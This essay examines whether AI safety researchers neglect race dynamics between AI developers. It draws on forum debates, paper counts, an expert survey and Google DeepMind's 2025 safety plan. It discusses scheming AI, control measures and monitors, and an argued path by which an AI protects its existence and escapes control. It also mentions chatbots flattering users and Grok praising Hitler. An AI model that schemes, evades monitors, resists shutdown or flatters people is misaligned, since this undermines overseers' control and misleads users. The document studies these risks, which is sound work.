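# Do AI safety researchers neglect competition between developers in their threat models?

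## The charge of neglect and the replies to it

AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of their technical work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The few companies that train the most capable models compete with one another. Critics, several of them safety researchers, say that technical alignment researchers assume a careful developer with time to spare and leave out this competition. Many alignment researchers reply that they discuss competition constantly and design their techniques around it.

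The *Threat Models* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument over neglect takes place, defines a threat model as a story of how a particular risk plays out. A usable threat model specifies who or what causes the harm, by which steps, and under which assumptions. Rohin Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divides a threat model into a development model, which explains how people come to build very powerful AI, and a risk model, which explains how that AI leads to catastrophe.

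### What competition does to a safety measure

Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to move faster, or to spend less on safety, because rivals may get ahead. How much room a developer has for safety measures depends on its lead, which is how far it is ahead of its nearest rival, usually given in months. Researchers call what a developer gives up for safety the alignment tax or safety tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* warns that the word "tax" can mislead, since a developer may give up time, computing power or performance as well as money. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk.

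A developer also has a safety budget, which is the usefulness or speed it will give up for safety. Roughly, it adopts a measure when the measure's tax fits within that budget. If it leads by three months and will use one of them for safety, it won't adopt a measure that takes two months, however well the measure works.

Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the alignment tax, which EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises. One is to get developers to accept the tax, by persuading them or helping them coordinate, and the other is to reduce it by making alignment methods cheaper. Reducing the tax is engineering work, so a researcher can spend years on a cheaper way of monitoring AI systems without writing about rival companies, even though rivalry is the reason cheapness matters. The topic of a paper is therefore a poor guide to whether its author has thought about races between developers.

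A threat model can leave industry out, take a fixed state of it as a premise, or include competition as a mechanism that drives events. The diagram in Shah's slides leaves industry out. One arrow runs from gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a model to reduce its errors) to powerful AI and another from powerful AI to "doom", and no company appears. Industry is a premise when a researcher supposes that a developer has a three-month lead and asks which precautions fit. Competition is a mechanism when one developer drops a safety limit, its rivals drop theirs to keep up, and harm follows from that sequence. Harm that arises this way, from the incentives and interactions of many actors with no single system or person at fault, is called structural risk.

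Leaving industry out is sometimes reasonable. *Threat Model Literature Review* groups accounts of catastrophe by technical cause, such as specification gaming, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not want. The reviewers judged each account by how well it helps to generate and rank alignment projects, and they caution against reading their judgements as overall verdicts. Competition between developers may matter little for that purpose, but it matters a great deal to whether anyone uses what the projects produce. Shah himself says that development models are crucial if solutions are to apply to real systems.

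### The charge

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made a moderate version of the charge in a LessWrong essay in March 2025. He wrote that alignment can suffice for safety only if no catastrophe results from systemic effects and the people in control of AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He doubts both conditions. If AI transforms the world and humanity survives, he argues, either some coalition monopolises the technology or it spreads. Casper thinks a monopoly is unlikely, pointing out that no country used nuclear weapons to take control of the world in the 1940s. He argues that once the technology has spread, some developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless.

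Casper also uses nuclear technology to illustrate what solved alignment would look like. Reactors reliably produce energy and bombs reliably destroy cities when their users want them to, but the danger of nuclear war remains for institutional reasons. He judges from the history of conflict and engineering disasters that people following the best safety practices of their day are very unlikely to trigger an AI catastrophe.

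Casper explains the field's emphasis on alignment partly by its recruits, who are mostly technical people trained to solve well-posed problems, and partly by its convenience for AI companies. A company that describes the danger as a technical problem can present itself as the one to solve it. He would rather the field work on government capacity, transparency, accountability and disaster preparedness. In an earlier post, he argued that ending the period of acute risk would take a regime that is exclusive, benevolent, stable and successful at alignment, and that establishing one is largely a governance problem.

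By June 2026 his position had hardened. In an interview with Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Casper said he would probably press a button that halted research on aligning systems smarter than people. He worries that if alignment work lowers the risk of building a powerful system, or only seems to, companies will build more such systems and the total risk may rise. This is analogous to the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient steam engines can raise total coal use by making steam power cheaper. He exempts work, including his own, that removes dangerous abilities from models.

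His best evidence is a case from image generation. In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2 with filtered training data, filters on use and a closed interface, and Casper says he has never found signs of an online community consistently using it for non-consensual deepfakes. Stable Diffusion, a comparable model that anyone could download, followed in August 2022, and its training data included a lot of pornography. A large trade in such deepfakes grew up around open models. OpenAI's precautions protected its own product but did very little to protect people from deepfakes made with other models.

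This is an example of one developer's safety failing to carry over to the rest of an industry, but it does not extend to every harm. DALL-E 2 could not stop Stable Diffusion, whereas a developer with a safe and very capable AI might use it to find and block attacks by less safe systems. Casper also estimates that for every catastrophe caused by a well-meaning developer following best practice, there will be 10 or 100 caused by someone who ignored it or meant harm. That ratio is a guess extrapolated from incidents such as the Grok chatbot praising Hitler, which he does not call devastating.

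A more pointed charge comes from people who design safety techniques for companies. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, laid the groundwork for it in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (January 2025). A safety case is a structured, auditable argument that an AI system is very unlikely to cause catastrophe given how its developer will use it. For Greenblatt, high assurance means an existential risk below perhaps 0.25% over the company's lifetime. He gives frontier companies less than a 20% chance of meeting that standard if, within four years, they build and use the first AI that outperforms top human experts.

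Part of the obstacle is technical. Scheming, in which an AI conceals its aims and works against its developers, is hard to rule out. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 15% chance that favourable evidence will bring the probability of scheming down to 3%. Even then, the developer would need a further argument with a likelihood ratio of 13 to 1 in favour of safety. Control measures, which try to prevent damage even from a scheming AI, might provide one. But Greenblatt sees perhaps a 40% chance that control can't deliver a tenfold improvement without burdening the company so heavily that it falls hopelessly behind more reckless ones.

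The other obstacle is competition. A company that waited until its safety case was complete would probably wait many years, and would lose its place at the frontier. Greenblatt would not want even a notably responsible company to wait, because it could use its own powerful AI, though not assured to be safe, to reduce the risk from everyone else's. He concedes that people have made the basic point many times, but complains that some in the field still act as though companies will produce these cases and would behave very differently if they could not.

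Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, went further in a comment on Greenblatt's post, writing that safety researchers in general focus "way too much" on scenarios with enough political will to use costly and inconvenient techniques. He gave two social reasons. Company staff would make their employer sound reckless if they accurately described how little delay it would tolerate. Safety-minded people outside the companies avoid discussing a future in which developers take only cheap precautions, because they fear making it respectable and hope that a large demand will make a smaller one easier to accept. Shlegeris thinks that, as a result, many people in the field have bad models of what developers will do.

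He offers an insider's impression and doesn't support it with a count. But if his two reasons are right, public writing will understate how much of a rush researchers expect developers to be in, because the people who know most have a motive to keep quiet.

*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (2025) argues that the neglected danger is people outside the frontier companies who build powerful systems from open models, which anyone can download, and take no precautions at all. Its author thinks that even racing companies and states will probably take some baseline precautions. The author asked several researchers about this problem in August 2024 and found most of them much less worried about open models than about the companies, commonly because they expected the companies' best models to stay well ahead. The author replies that a lag of under a year is too short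 for governments to negotiate and enforce global rules. The author repeated the charge in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026), this time against defences that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed.

A minority on LessWrong and the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, holds that competition makes alignment impossible. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous author, first stated this view in *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, an essay of about March 2025. A. Nobody argues that safeguards reduce performance, a penalty known as the alignment tax, so developers who skip them outcompete those who don't. A worldwide ban would fail because governments would continue in secret and companies would evade the rules. Someone therefore builds a very capable AI without adequate safeguards. This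 AI comes to protect its own existence, either because staying switched on helps with almost any long task or because a military or a company designs it that way. It then escapes human control, and humanity dies out. Despite the title, A. Nobody says that any competition among companies or nations would lead to the same outcome, only more slowly than capitalism would.

A. Nobody wrote *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction* with ChatGPT's help and included the chatbot's praise of its logic as support. One reader on the EA Forum replied that a chatbot reflects the frame its user supplies, so its agreement is no evidence for the argument. The essay's argument also requires the alignment tax to be large at every stage, but buyers want AI that does what they ask, so a developer that can supply it has something to sell. The essay also assumes that any sufficiently capable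 AI will rewrite the goals people gave it, a claim that has nothing to do with markets. If that were true, a monopolist with unlimited time would fail as well, and competition would only make the failure come sooner. A LessWrong commenter disputed this premise, arguing that a system that pursues a goal has a reason to keep it, because changing the goal would defeat it.

A. Nobody's usual answer to objections is that coordination fails if even one developer breaks ranks, and that one hostile AI is enough to cause extinction. The second claim assumes that a single unaligned system could defeat all the aligned ones, including those of developers with more computing power. Without that assumption, the argument shows only that some developers will probably skip alignment. That is a serious problem, but it concerns adoption and leaves open whether alignment can succeed where people try it. The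 later book version, *Driven to Extinction*, softens the wording, calling AI "overwhelmingly unlikely" to remain under human control for long.

### The replies

Steven Byrnes, who works mainly on technical alignment research, replied in the comments under Casper's essay. He denied that people in his line of work generally think a technical solution would be sufficient. He wrote that practically every technical alignment researcher he could think of talks about governance and competitive races to the bottom "all the time these days". He asked Casper to name someone who thought a technical solution would be enough, and suggested Amodei as a possible example.

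The written record gives Byrnes some support. In December 2022, Conjecture, an AI safety company, published a discussion between Christiano and its own Gabriel Alfour, in which Alfour gives a race to the bottom as his first reason for pessimism about alignment. The charge of neglect also supports Byrnes, since Greenblatt and Shlegeris, who make it, are technical safety researchers and base their case on competition.

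Casper did not name anyone. He replied that he was not interested in words, and that large parts of the community act as if alignment were enough, including most people who work on scalable alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and deception. Byrnes called this circular, because if the community is defined as the people who do technical work, its actions will of course be technical work. As examples of other actions, he noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had left technical alignment for governance, and guessed that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours was steering about as many people into governance and outreach as into alignment. He said the funder Open Philanthropy was perhaps dividing its money similarly, though he admitted he did not know the ratio.

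Byrnes is right about definitions, but Casper's standard still works, and works better, if we judge alignment research by the sort of developer it requires instead of by its topic. Two people may both study deception, but if one designs a check that delays a product launch by a day and the other designs one that delays it by a year, they are making very different assumptions about industry.

Byrnes also argued that both kinds of work are needed. He wrote that to survive, humanity must either never build superintelligence, or both invent adequate practices and make sure the relevant people follow them. He compared this to laboratory biosafety. He complained that the Wuhan Institute of Virology still studies potential pandemic viruses under BSL-2, a low level of containment, although the much stricter BSL-4 exists. Yet nobody concludes that inventing BSL-4 was a waste of time. In his view,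 the world needs people who develop strict containment and make it cheap and easy to use, people who press laboratories to adopt it, and people who argue against doing the riskiest research at all.

The analogy is a good reply to anyone who thinks unused precautions are worthless, but Casper answered that he does not think this. He is glad that BSL-4 exists, and objects that the frontier companies and their allies give alignment more attention than its usefulness merits. The analogy doesn't show how many people each job needs. It also doesn't address his worry about perverse effects, since better containment may also encourage laboratories to take on viruses they would otherwise have left alone. It does show that technical work can take competition into account in a way that is easy to miss, because requiring a precaution to be "cheap and easy to use" only makes sense if its users are under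 pressure.

Part of the disagreement was about how hard alignment is rather than about competition. Casper told Byrnes he thought it more likely than not that people are already good enough at alignment. Byrnes expects future AI to differ from today's in ways that make alignment much harder. Someone who thinks the technical problem is nearly solved will naturally see further work on it as neglect of everything else. Byrnes suggested that Casper should have argued in two separate essays that alignment is easy and that governance is going badly, and said he would have agreed with the second.

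Another commenter said they do technical safety work because of comparative advantage: they are best suited to it. They agree with Casper's general view of the problem and direct almost all of their donations to AI governance. They had the impression, though not a very confident one, that most technical safety researchers around Berkeley and San Francisco are in a similar position. This seems a sound defence of individuals. But if everyone in the field does what their training suits them for, the balance of research follows the recruits' training rather than the risks, which is what Casper said had happened.

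In a further reply in the same thread, a commenter accepted that competition is a problem now but argued that greater intelligence can solve most coordination problems. A world with controlled or aligned AI far more capable than people would therefore not face today's institutional difficulties. On this view, alignment comes first because it provides the means to solve the other problems. Casper does not expect AI to change the world so abruptly. Even if he is wrong, developers must first get through the period of racing before such AI exists.

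Shlegeris gave a different defence of technical research in 2025, in a comment on *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*. He distinguished between whether researchers consider that developers may be very incautious and whether their technical research focuses on that possibility. His own work is on techniques a developer could use to reduce the risk from misaligned AI while still getting as much value from the AI as it needs. He wrote that such work must by definition imagine a developer who wants to reduce the risk, since nobody else would use the techniques. He added that the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have aligned or controlled their models, because those models can help defend against the others.

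This is consistent with his complaint about political will, though the two comments may seem to conflict. Research on safety techniques has to assume that developers have some willingness to use them, even if they would accept only a week's delay. It does not have to assume an idealised developer that shares the researcher's concern about risk and has the resources to carry out whatever the researcher proposes. The definitional reply therefore defends the existence of technical safety research, but does not address how large a safety budget any particular piece of that research assumes.

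Researchers' beliefs about competition can therefore differ from the assumptions in their work, and the two call for different evidence. Beliefs are hard to recover from publications. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 experts because so many of the field's opinions exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversation, and the silence Shlegeris describes would hide more of them. Assumptions are easier to identify in published work. A count of safety papers by topic gives a rough measure, and research plans that state how much time and money a developer will spare, as some of Redwood Research's do, give a more precise one.

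## What published safety research covers

Casper wanted to judge the field by its actions, and published papers are the easiest to count. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and identified 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability. Five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) account for 383 of the 1,178, and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington) for the other 795.

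The researchers found most of the papers by searching OpenAlex, an open index of academic work, for terms such as "language model" and "transformer". OpenAlex had nothing from Anthropic, so they added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. To pick out the safety research, they searched for words such as "safety", "bias", "risk" and "testing", which kept about half of the papers. An OpenAI language model then rejected about two-thirds of those. A language model also assigned each remaining paper to one of eight categories based on its title and abstract. For most comparisons, the researchers split credit by authorship, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

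The eight categories are testing and evaluation, alignment, interpretability, ethics and bias, privacy and security, policy and governance, the safety of AI agents, and risks after deployment. None is for competition between developers. The definition of the last category mentions commercial incentives, but only those built into products, as in a chatbot designed to keep people talking. A paper on how a race shortens safety testing might have gone under policy and governance or under testing and evaluation, so the count doesn't measure how many papers discuss races.

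### Before and after deployment

Strauss and colleagues mainly examined whether researchers study AI systems in the laboratory or in use. This matters because some failures are discovered only in use, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of ChatGPT in April 2025. They concluded that companies increasingly concentrate on alignment and testing before deployment and neglect what happens afterwards.

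They give no overall split between the two kinds of work. The closest figure is an estimate that 15–35% of the testing and evaluation papers deal substantively with deployed systems. Two language models produced that estimate, and both left many papers unclassified.

The study's most prominent finding is that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers on generative AI deal with high-risk uses and harms. These are percentages of all generative AI papers, not of safety papers. They come from a separate keyword search, and many of the papers it found were not classed as safety research, including 82% of those on finance. The table gives the counts for each topic, with credit split by authorship, and its last column divides the university figure by the company figure.

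| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Auditing and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
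| All generative AI research | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |

### The commercial explanation

Strauss and colleagues offer two causes for the pattern. The first is that a company has little to gain from publishing evidence that its product misleads or harms people, because customers, regulators and litigants could all use it. The second is that alignment and evaluation research grew out of worries about existential risk, and they argue that researchers in this tradition see the model itself as the source of danger. This is close to the charge of neglect, since researchers who think this way may pay less attention to the company that sells the model.

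Some of the data fit the commercial explanation. Companies published less than half as much as universities overall. They published comparatively little on medicine and misinformation, but almost as much as universities on factual and coding errors. Customers will pay for a more accurate model, so companies have a reason to work on those errors whether or not they care about safety. Publication also fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. The *Financial Times* reported that the company was holding back research to protect its competitive position.

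Other figures fit less well with the idea that fear of liability kept companies quiet. If it had, we would expect the widest gaps on auditing, persuasion and copyright, where findings could embarrass a company most, but the ratios on those topics are close to or below the general ratio of 2.3. These ratios are based on very few papers (two company papers on copyright), so they are weak evidence either way. Several universities also published less in 2024, even though they have no products to protect.

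The universities' figure of 6% is a bigger difficulty, because if academics also largely ignore these topics, the commercial interests of AI companies can't be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues offer a partial answer. They argue that companies keep the records of how people use their systems, so outsiders lack the data to study deployment. This is plausible, but a count of papers can't confirm it. The study also has no measure of commercial pressure, such as revenue, release dates or lawsuits. A direct test would be to check whether a company publishes less on a topic after someone sues it or a rival launches a competing product.

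Google DeepMind, which in this dataset includes the rest of Google, produced 969 of the 1,527 company papers, while OpenAI produced 64 and Anthropic 62. The 4% figure is therefore weak evidence about research at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The 2024 mapping and its predictions

An earlier count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), addressed incentives more directly. Written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, it classified 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about making better use of human feedback in training, 24% about interpretability, 13% about robustness to unusual inputs and 11% about safety evaluations. The remaining eleven papers covered five other topics, and two more topics had no papers.

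For each topic, Delaney and colleagues asked whether the research would improve a company's reputation, help it satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. Human feedback does well. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots much more helpful, so it earns companies more than it costs. Research on stopping AI systems from seeking power does badly, because the ability to plan and pursue goals, which enables power-seeking, is also a large part of what customers want from an AI agent.

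They predicted that companies would continue to have little reason to study three topics:

- **Model organisms of misalignment** are simple AI systems that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise faulty in order to study the fault. Publishing such work may alarm the public and encourage regulation, and a company that knows of a danger is easier to sue for negligence.
- **Multi-agent safety** concerns harm from AI systems interacting with one another. When several companies' systems cause an accident together, it is hard to say whom to blame, so no single company has much reason to prevent it.
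- **Safety by design** means replacing today's training methods with ones that allow much stronger guarantees. This could take many years, and the first such systems might be less capable.

*AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, a follow-up by Delaney and Guest, called on governments and philanthropists to fill the gaps. The later study by Strauss and colleagues partly tests the second prediction. It found very little company research on the safety of AI agents up to March 2025, despite a boom in products that use them. The first prediction was less certain from the start. Anthropic's researchers had pioneered model organisms, and Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that Anthropic might continue this work against its commercial interest. Their analysis had left out the values of companies' staff and leaders.

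### What a count of papers misses

Both counts have gaps, even by their own criteria. An OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations, seems to be missing from the data that Strauss and colleagues used. The 2024 mapping was corrected after a coding error excluded some papers. Even then, Arthur Conmy, commenting on a LessWrong post by Stein-Perlman (2024), *IAPS*, estimated that the mapping's data missed about half of Google DeepMind's work on interpretability, his own field.

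Unpublished work is a larger problem. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company may keep safety research secret because it also improves products, or because publishing it would show attackers how to defeat a safeguard. Competition thus reduces the evidence about how companies respond to it. If a topic has few papers, companies may be neglecting it or may consider their work on it too valuable to share.

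Whether the charge of neglect holds up depends mostly on which papers are sampled. The 2024 mapping covered only technical work on building safe systems, and explicitly excluded technical work on governance and on the wider setting in which AI operates. Strauss and colleagues included governance, but only papers with an author at one of the eleven institutions they sampled, so a paper written entirely by staff of Redwood Research or the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy would not count. The 2024 mapping is itself a study by safety researchers of how commercial pressure shapes safety work, and it falls outside both samples.

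Academic reviews also overlook competition. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search that closed in November 2023. They found eight types of risk, including adversarial attacks, unsafe exploration and lack of monitoring. All eight are faults in an AI system or in people's control over it, and none concerns competition. But they excluded any paper whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe algorithms, which would remove most work on races between developers. They also left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the argument about competition takes place, though they acknowledge that both are central to the field.

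Even a complete list of safety papers would not show which risks their authors worry about. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three aims that researchers call alignment: making AI do its tasks reliably, preventing it from worsening social problems, and preventing it from taking over. These aims can conflict. A researcher worried about misinformation will welcome a method that stops a model from inventing facts, but one worried about takeover may object to it because it makes the model more competent without making its goals any safer. Counting papers by topic would put both researchers in the same group.

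### Surveys of risk scenarios

Another approach is to ask people what they expect to go wrong. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reported a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) have since supplied some in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in three rounds. After each round the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own, a procedure known as the Delphi method.

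One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to develop and deploy AI and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. Its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, tied for highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. Misalignment was not in the top five. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competition leads to catastrophe by 2030 (for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion) if organisations and governments add no new safeguards.

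With "pragmatic" and cost-effective safeguards, the estimate falls to 7%. The estimate for dangerous capabilities falls from 21.5% to 12%. Saeri and colleagues warn that the largest risks may fall most simply because they start highest. That can't fully explain the result for competition, which started lower and fell by about as much. The experts may think that races are relatively easy to restrain. But the scenario assumes that organisations make the effort, and competition is a main reason why they might not. Saeri and colleagues make this point in their discussion, where they say that a developer that slows down bears the disadvantage alone, while everyone shares the benefit.

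This is good evidence that AI experts in general take competition seriously, but weaker evidence about alignment researchers. The panel covered subjects from fraud to environmental harm, and each expert rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, so only experts who already knew about competition rated it. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competition was not among the five most common choices. However, competition causes harm through other risks on the list, such as dangerous capabilities, so some experts may have chosen the harm instead of its cause.

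### Coding for the assumed developer

The charge of neglect is about assumptions, whereas the survey measures beliefs and the counts measure topics. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) show how to measure assumptions in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a study of what alignment researchers mean by "human values". From 576 papers that cite four influential works on alignment, they selected 94 and read them by hand, answering a fixed set of questions about each, such as whether it treats values as measurable. Each question had two possible answers, plus "not applicable" for papers that left the matter unclear. They added a question on whether a paper defines values at all after noticing how few did, and found that most of the 94 did not.

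Someone could do the same for the developer that each paper assumes. The questions might include:

- How much money, computing power or delay would the method cost, and did the researchers measure this?
- Does the method require a developer with a lead, and if so, how long a lead?
- Does it still reduce risk if rival developers don't use it?
- Is industry absent from the paper's threat model, a premise of it or a mechanism in it?

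Many papers would probably leave most of these questions unanswered, but that alone would not prove neglect, since some papers have no need to mention developers. The evidence would be stronger if papers that recommend a costly safeguard rarely said who could afford it. At least two people should code each paper independently, because readers' own views can easily affect how they judge an unstated assumption. The sample should also include forum posts and research plans, where researchers have more space to explain whom their work is for.

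Two topics from the 2024 mapping show how much the results could differ from a count. In one form of AI control, a weaker but trusted model checks code written by a stronger model that may be misaligned. This assumes the developer will keep using a model it does not trust. Safety by design, at its most ambitious, assumes the developer will give up the most successful training method and wait for a safer one. Delaney and colleagues list both as technical research on safe AI development, but a developer with a three-month lead could use only the first.

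## Google DeepMind's 2025 technical safety plan

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025, Google DeepMind's Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) name competition between developers as a danger but leave it out of their plan. They describe in more than a hundred pages how the company could prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly defined as a system as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper sets out their whole research programme, which makes its assumptions about developers easier to find. Its lead author, Rohin Shah, runs the company's AGI safety and alignment team.

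### Four risk areas

| Risk area | Definition | Example | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately has the AI cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure | Yes |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | It gives answers that it knows are wrong but that human checkers accept | Yes |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing that it will | It overloads a power line that needed maintenance | No |
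| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | AI systems gradually take over political and economic decisions | No |

"Knowingly" here covers anything that researchers could in principle find inside the AI or its training process, even if the AI could not put it into words. A model that rejects loan applications because of an applicant's ethnicity therefore counts as misaligned.

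Shah and colleagues grouped risks by the kind of remedy they need instead of by outcome, so loss of control can fall under any of three headings. It is misuse if someone deliberately sets an AI loose, misalignment if the AI escapes against its developer's wishes, and a structural risk if society gradually hands over control.

The plan leaves out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment, already makes severe harm from human error extremely unlikely and should work for AI as well. It leaves out structural risks because they form a much bigger category and each may need its own approach. A developer is also badly placed to deal with them, since the solutions often require new norms or institutions and may need political debate.

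Google DeepMind's examples of structural risk include AI companions that draw people away from real relationships, dictatorships that AI surveillance makes permanent, and a whole population relying on one AI assistant for moral decisions. They discuss a race between AI developers in the paper's introduction, not among these examples. They write there that if an incautious developer races ahead, restraint by the others may not accomplish very much, but they put the problem out of scope because it needs "wider societal engagement". In their discussion of mistakes, they do include competition as a mechanism, warning that armed forces under competitive pressure might deploy an AI despite the risks.

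The omission is deliberate. Allan Dafoe, one of the paper's authors, also co-wrote the 2019 article that it cites on structural risk.

### What the plan assumes

Shah and colleagues state five assumptions about AI progress:

- Today's methods, which apply ever more computing power and data to learning and search, will remain the main route to more capable AI for the foreseeable future.
- AI capabilities will not stop at the human level.
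- Nobody knows when very powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible.
- AI that automates research could produce better AI, which would speed up research further.
- Progress is roughly continuous, with no large jumps in capability unless computing power or research effort also jumps.

Because powerful AI may come soon, Google DeepMind wants an "anytime" approach, using measures that a company could quickly add to its existing training process. It accepts that this favours rough methods over ones with stronger theoretical guarantees, which may not be ready in time. It also matters that AI capabilities improve without large jumps, because the company can then test its methods on each generation of AI and correct them for the next.

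None of the five assumptions is about the developer. But the plan works only if the developer detects dangerous capabilities in time, applies the safety measures, and holds a model back when the case for its safety fails.

Detection relies on indirect tests. Researchers can't ethically check whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with an AI's help, so they might check whether the AI helps someone pass an exam on making pathogens. Developers also can't test constantly, so they set the warning threshold below the dangerous level, leaving a safety buffer measured in computing power or months. A buffer of a few months would protect much less if research sped up as the fourth assumption allows.

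Commercial pressure affects the tests too. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in December 2025, Shah said that companies try to keep launch schedules as short as possible, so requiring tests before each launch encourages fast tests. His team can insist on more time, but "not an infinite amount". He prefers to rely on the buffer and on recent tests of earlier models, except when testing whether a model is inclined to misbehave, because small changes in training can alter that a lot.

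Shah and colleagues also try to lower the "alignment tax", the development speed and performance lost by making AI safer. They note that strong security often slows development and restricts useful applications, so they would impose it only once tests show a dangerous capability. For monitoring, they propose that a system using little compute check everything and pass only suspicious cases to one that uses more. They want researchers to measure how much performance each safer design loses, and then reduce that loss. They doubt the value of "quantilizers", AI systems that pick at random from their best few options instead of always taking the top one, because the loss of performance would be too great.

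The third requirement concerns safety cases, the structured arguments that Greenblatt doubts companies will complete to a high standard. Shah and colleagues describe two safety cases that a developer could make against misalignment. The first is that the AI is incapable of severe harm, though they expect this argument may soon stop applying. The second is that safeguards would catch the AI if it tried to cause such harm. They explain how a red team could test the second argument by trying to defeat the safeguards.

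The company's executives decide whether to act on a failed argument. Shah told 80,000 Hours that his team's role is advisory. If he thinks a model is unsafe, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan, who also co-leads the later stages of training for Gemini, Google's main AI model. If she agrees, she can recommend against the launch, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule them both. Shah dislikes the idea of a veto because it treats the company as an adversary. Keeping the team advisory may be sensible management, but it leaves the final decision on safety with people who are also responsible for keeping up with rivals.

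The developer described in the plan is therefore only partly idealised. It is short of time and cares how much safety measures would reduce performance or cause delay. However, the plan assumes that the developer wants to apply the measures, and gives no figure for the lost performance or delay it would accept. Unlike some other research plans, it also doesn't state how far ahead of its competitors the developer is, so a reader can't work out which measures the developer would still apply in a close race.

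### A chain of conditions

Michael Dickens, in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, calls this the best plan he knows of from a frontier company, but objects to its structure. He calls it "depth-first", meaning that it follows a single path on which each step depends on some condition. He lists eight conditions and argues that the whole plan fails if any one of them is false:

1. Capabilities improve fairly predictably, without unexpectedly large jumps.
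2. Once stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out safety measures.
3. Google, or somebody else, can tell what level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests reveal dangerous capabilities where they exist.
5. The AI that helps with alignment research is itself aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or it does not need to be aligned.
6. Google spends enough of its computing power on alignment research instead of something more profitable.
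7. An AI good enough to solve alignment is not itself an existential threat.
8. An AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment.

Even if each condition is likely to hold, all of them holding together may not be. Eight independent conditions that each have a 90% chance of holding would all hold only 43% of the time.

Dickens wants "breadth-first" plans, in which several measures depend on different conditions, so that some still work if others fail. He sees a little of this in DeepMind's plan, whose two lines of defence are training the AI to be aligned and limiting the damage if it is not. He would like companies to publish what they will do if a step in their main plan fails, and governments to require plans for a range of scenarios, such as faster and slower AI progress.

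His chain of conditions is somewhat too long for the systems that the plan mostly covers. The last four all concern using AI to align more powerful AI. Shah and colleagues expect to rely on this if anyone builds superintelligence, but they defer the new risks of superintelligence to later work and say that automating safety research is not the plan's main target.

But the remaining conditions are not independent, partly because of competition. A close race would leave less time to develop and test safety measures. Using computing power for alignment would also put a developer at a greater disadvantage, because rivals would be using theirs to get ahead. DeepMind's two lines of defence can fail for different technical reasons, but the same company has to pay for both, so adding more techniques would not fully solve the problem.

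### Shah's replies on planning

Shah has addressed similar criticism in later online discussions, though not in reply to Dickens. He rejects the claim that every company's plan is to have AI do its alignment research, at least for Google DeepMind. He compares using AI in research to a manager hiring people more able than himself. The manager gets more done and takes on some risk, but it would be misleading to call hiring his whole plan. One critic answered that these hires would be ten thousand copies of one person, thinking 50 times faster than everyone else, so a single bad choice could spread through the organisation. Shah thought this was not very different from Pichai's position as head of Google, and said he would be far more optimistic if AI were only going to be that powerful.

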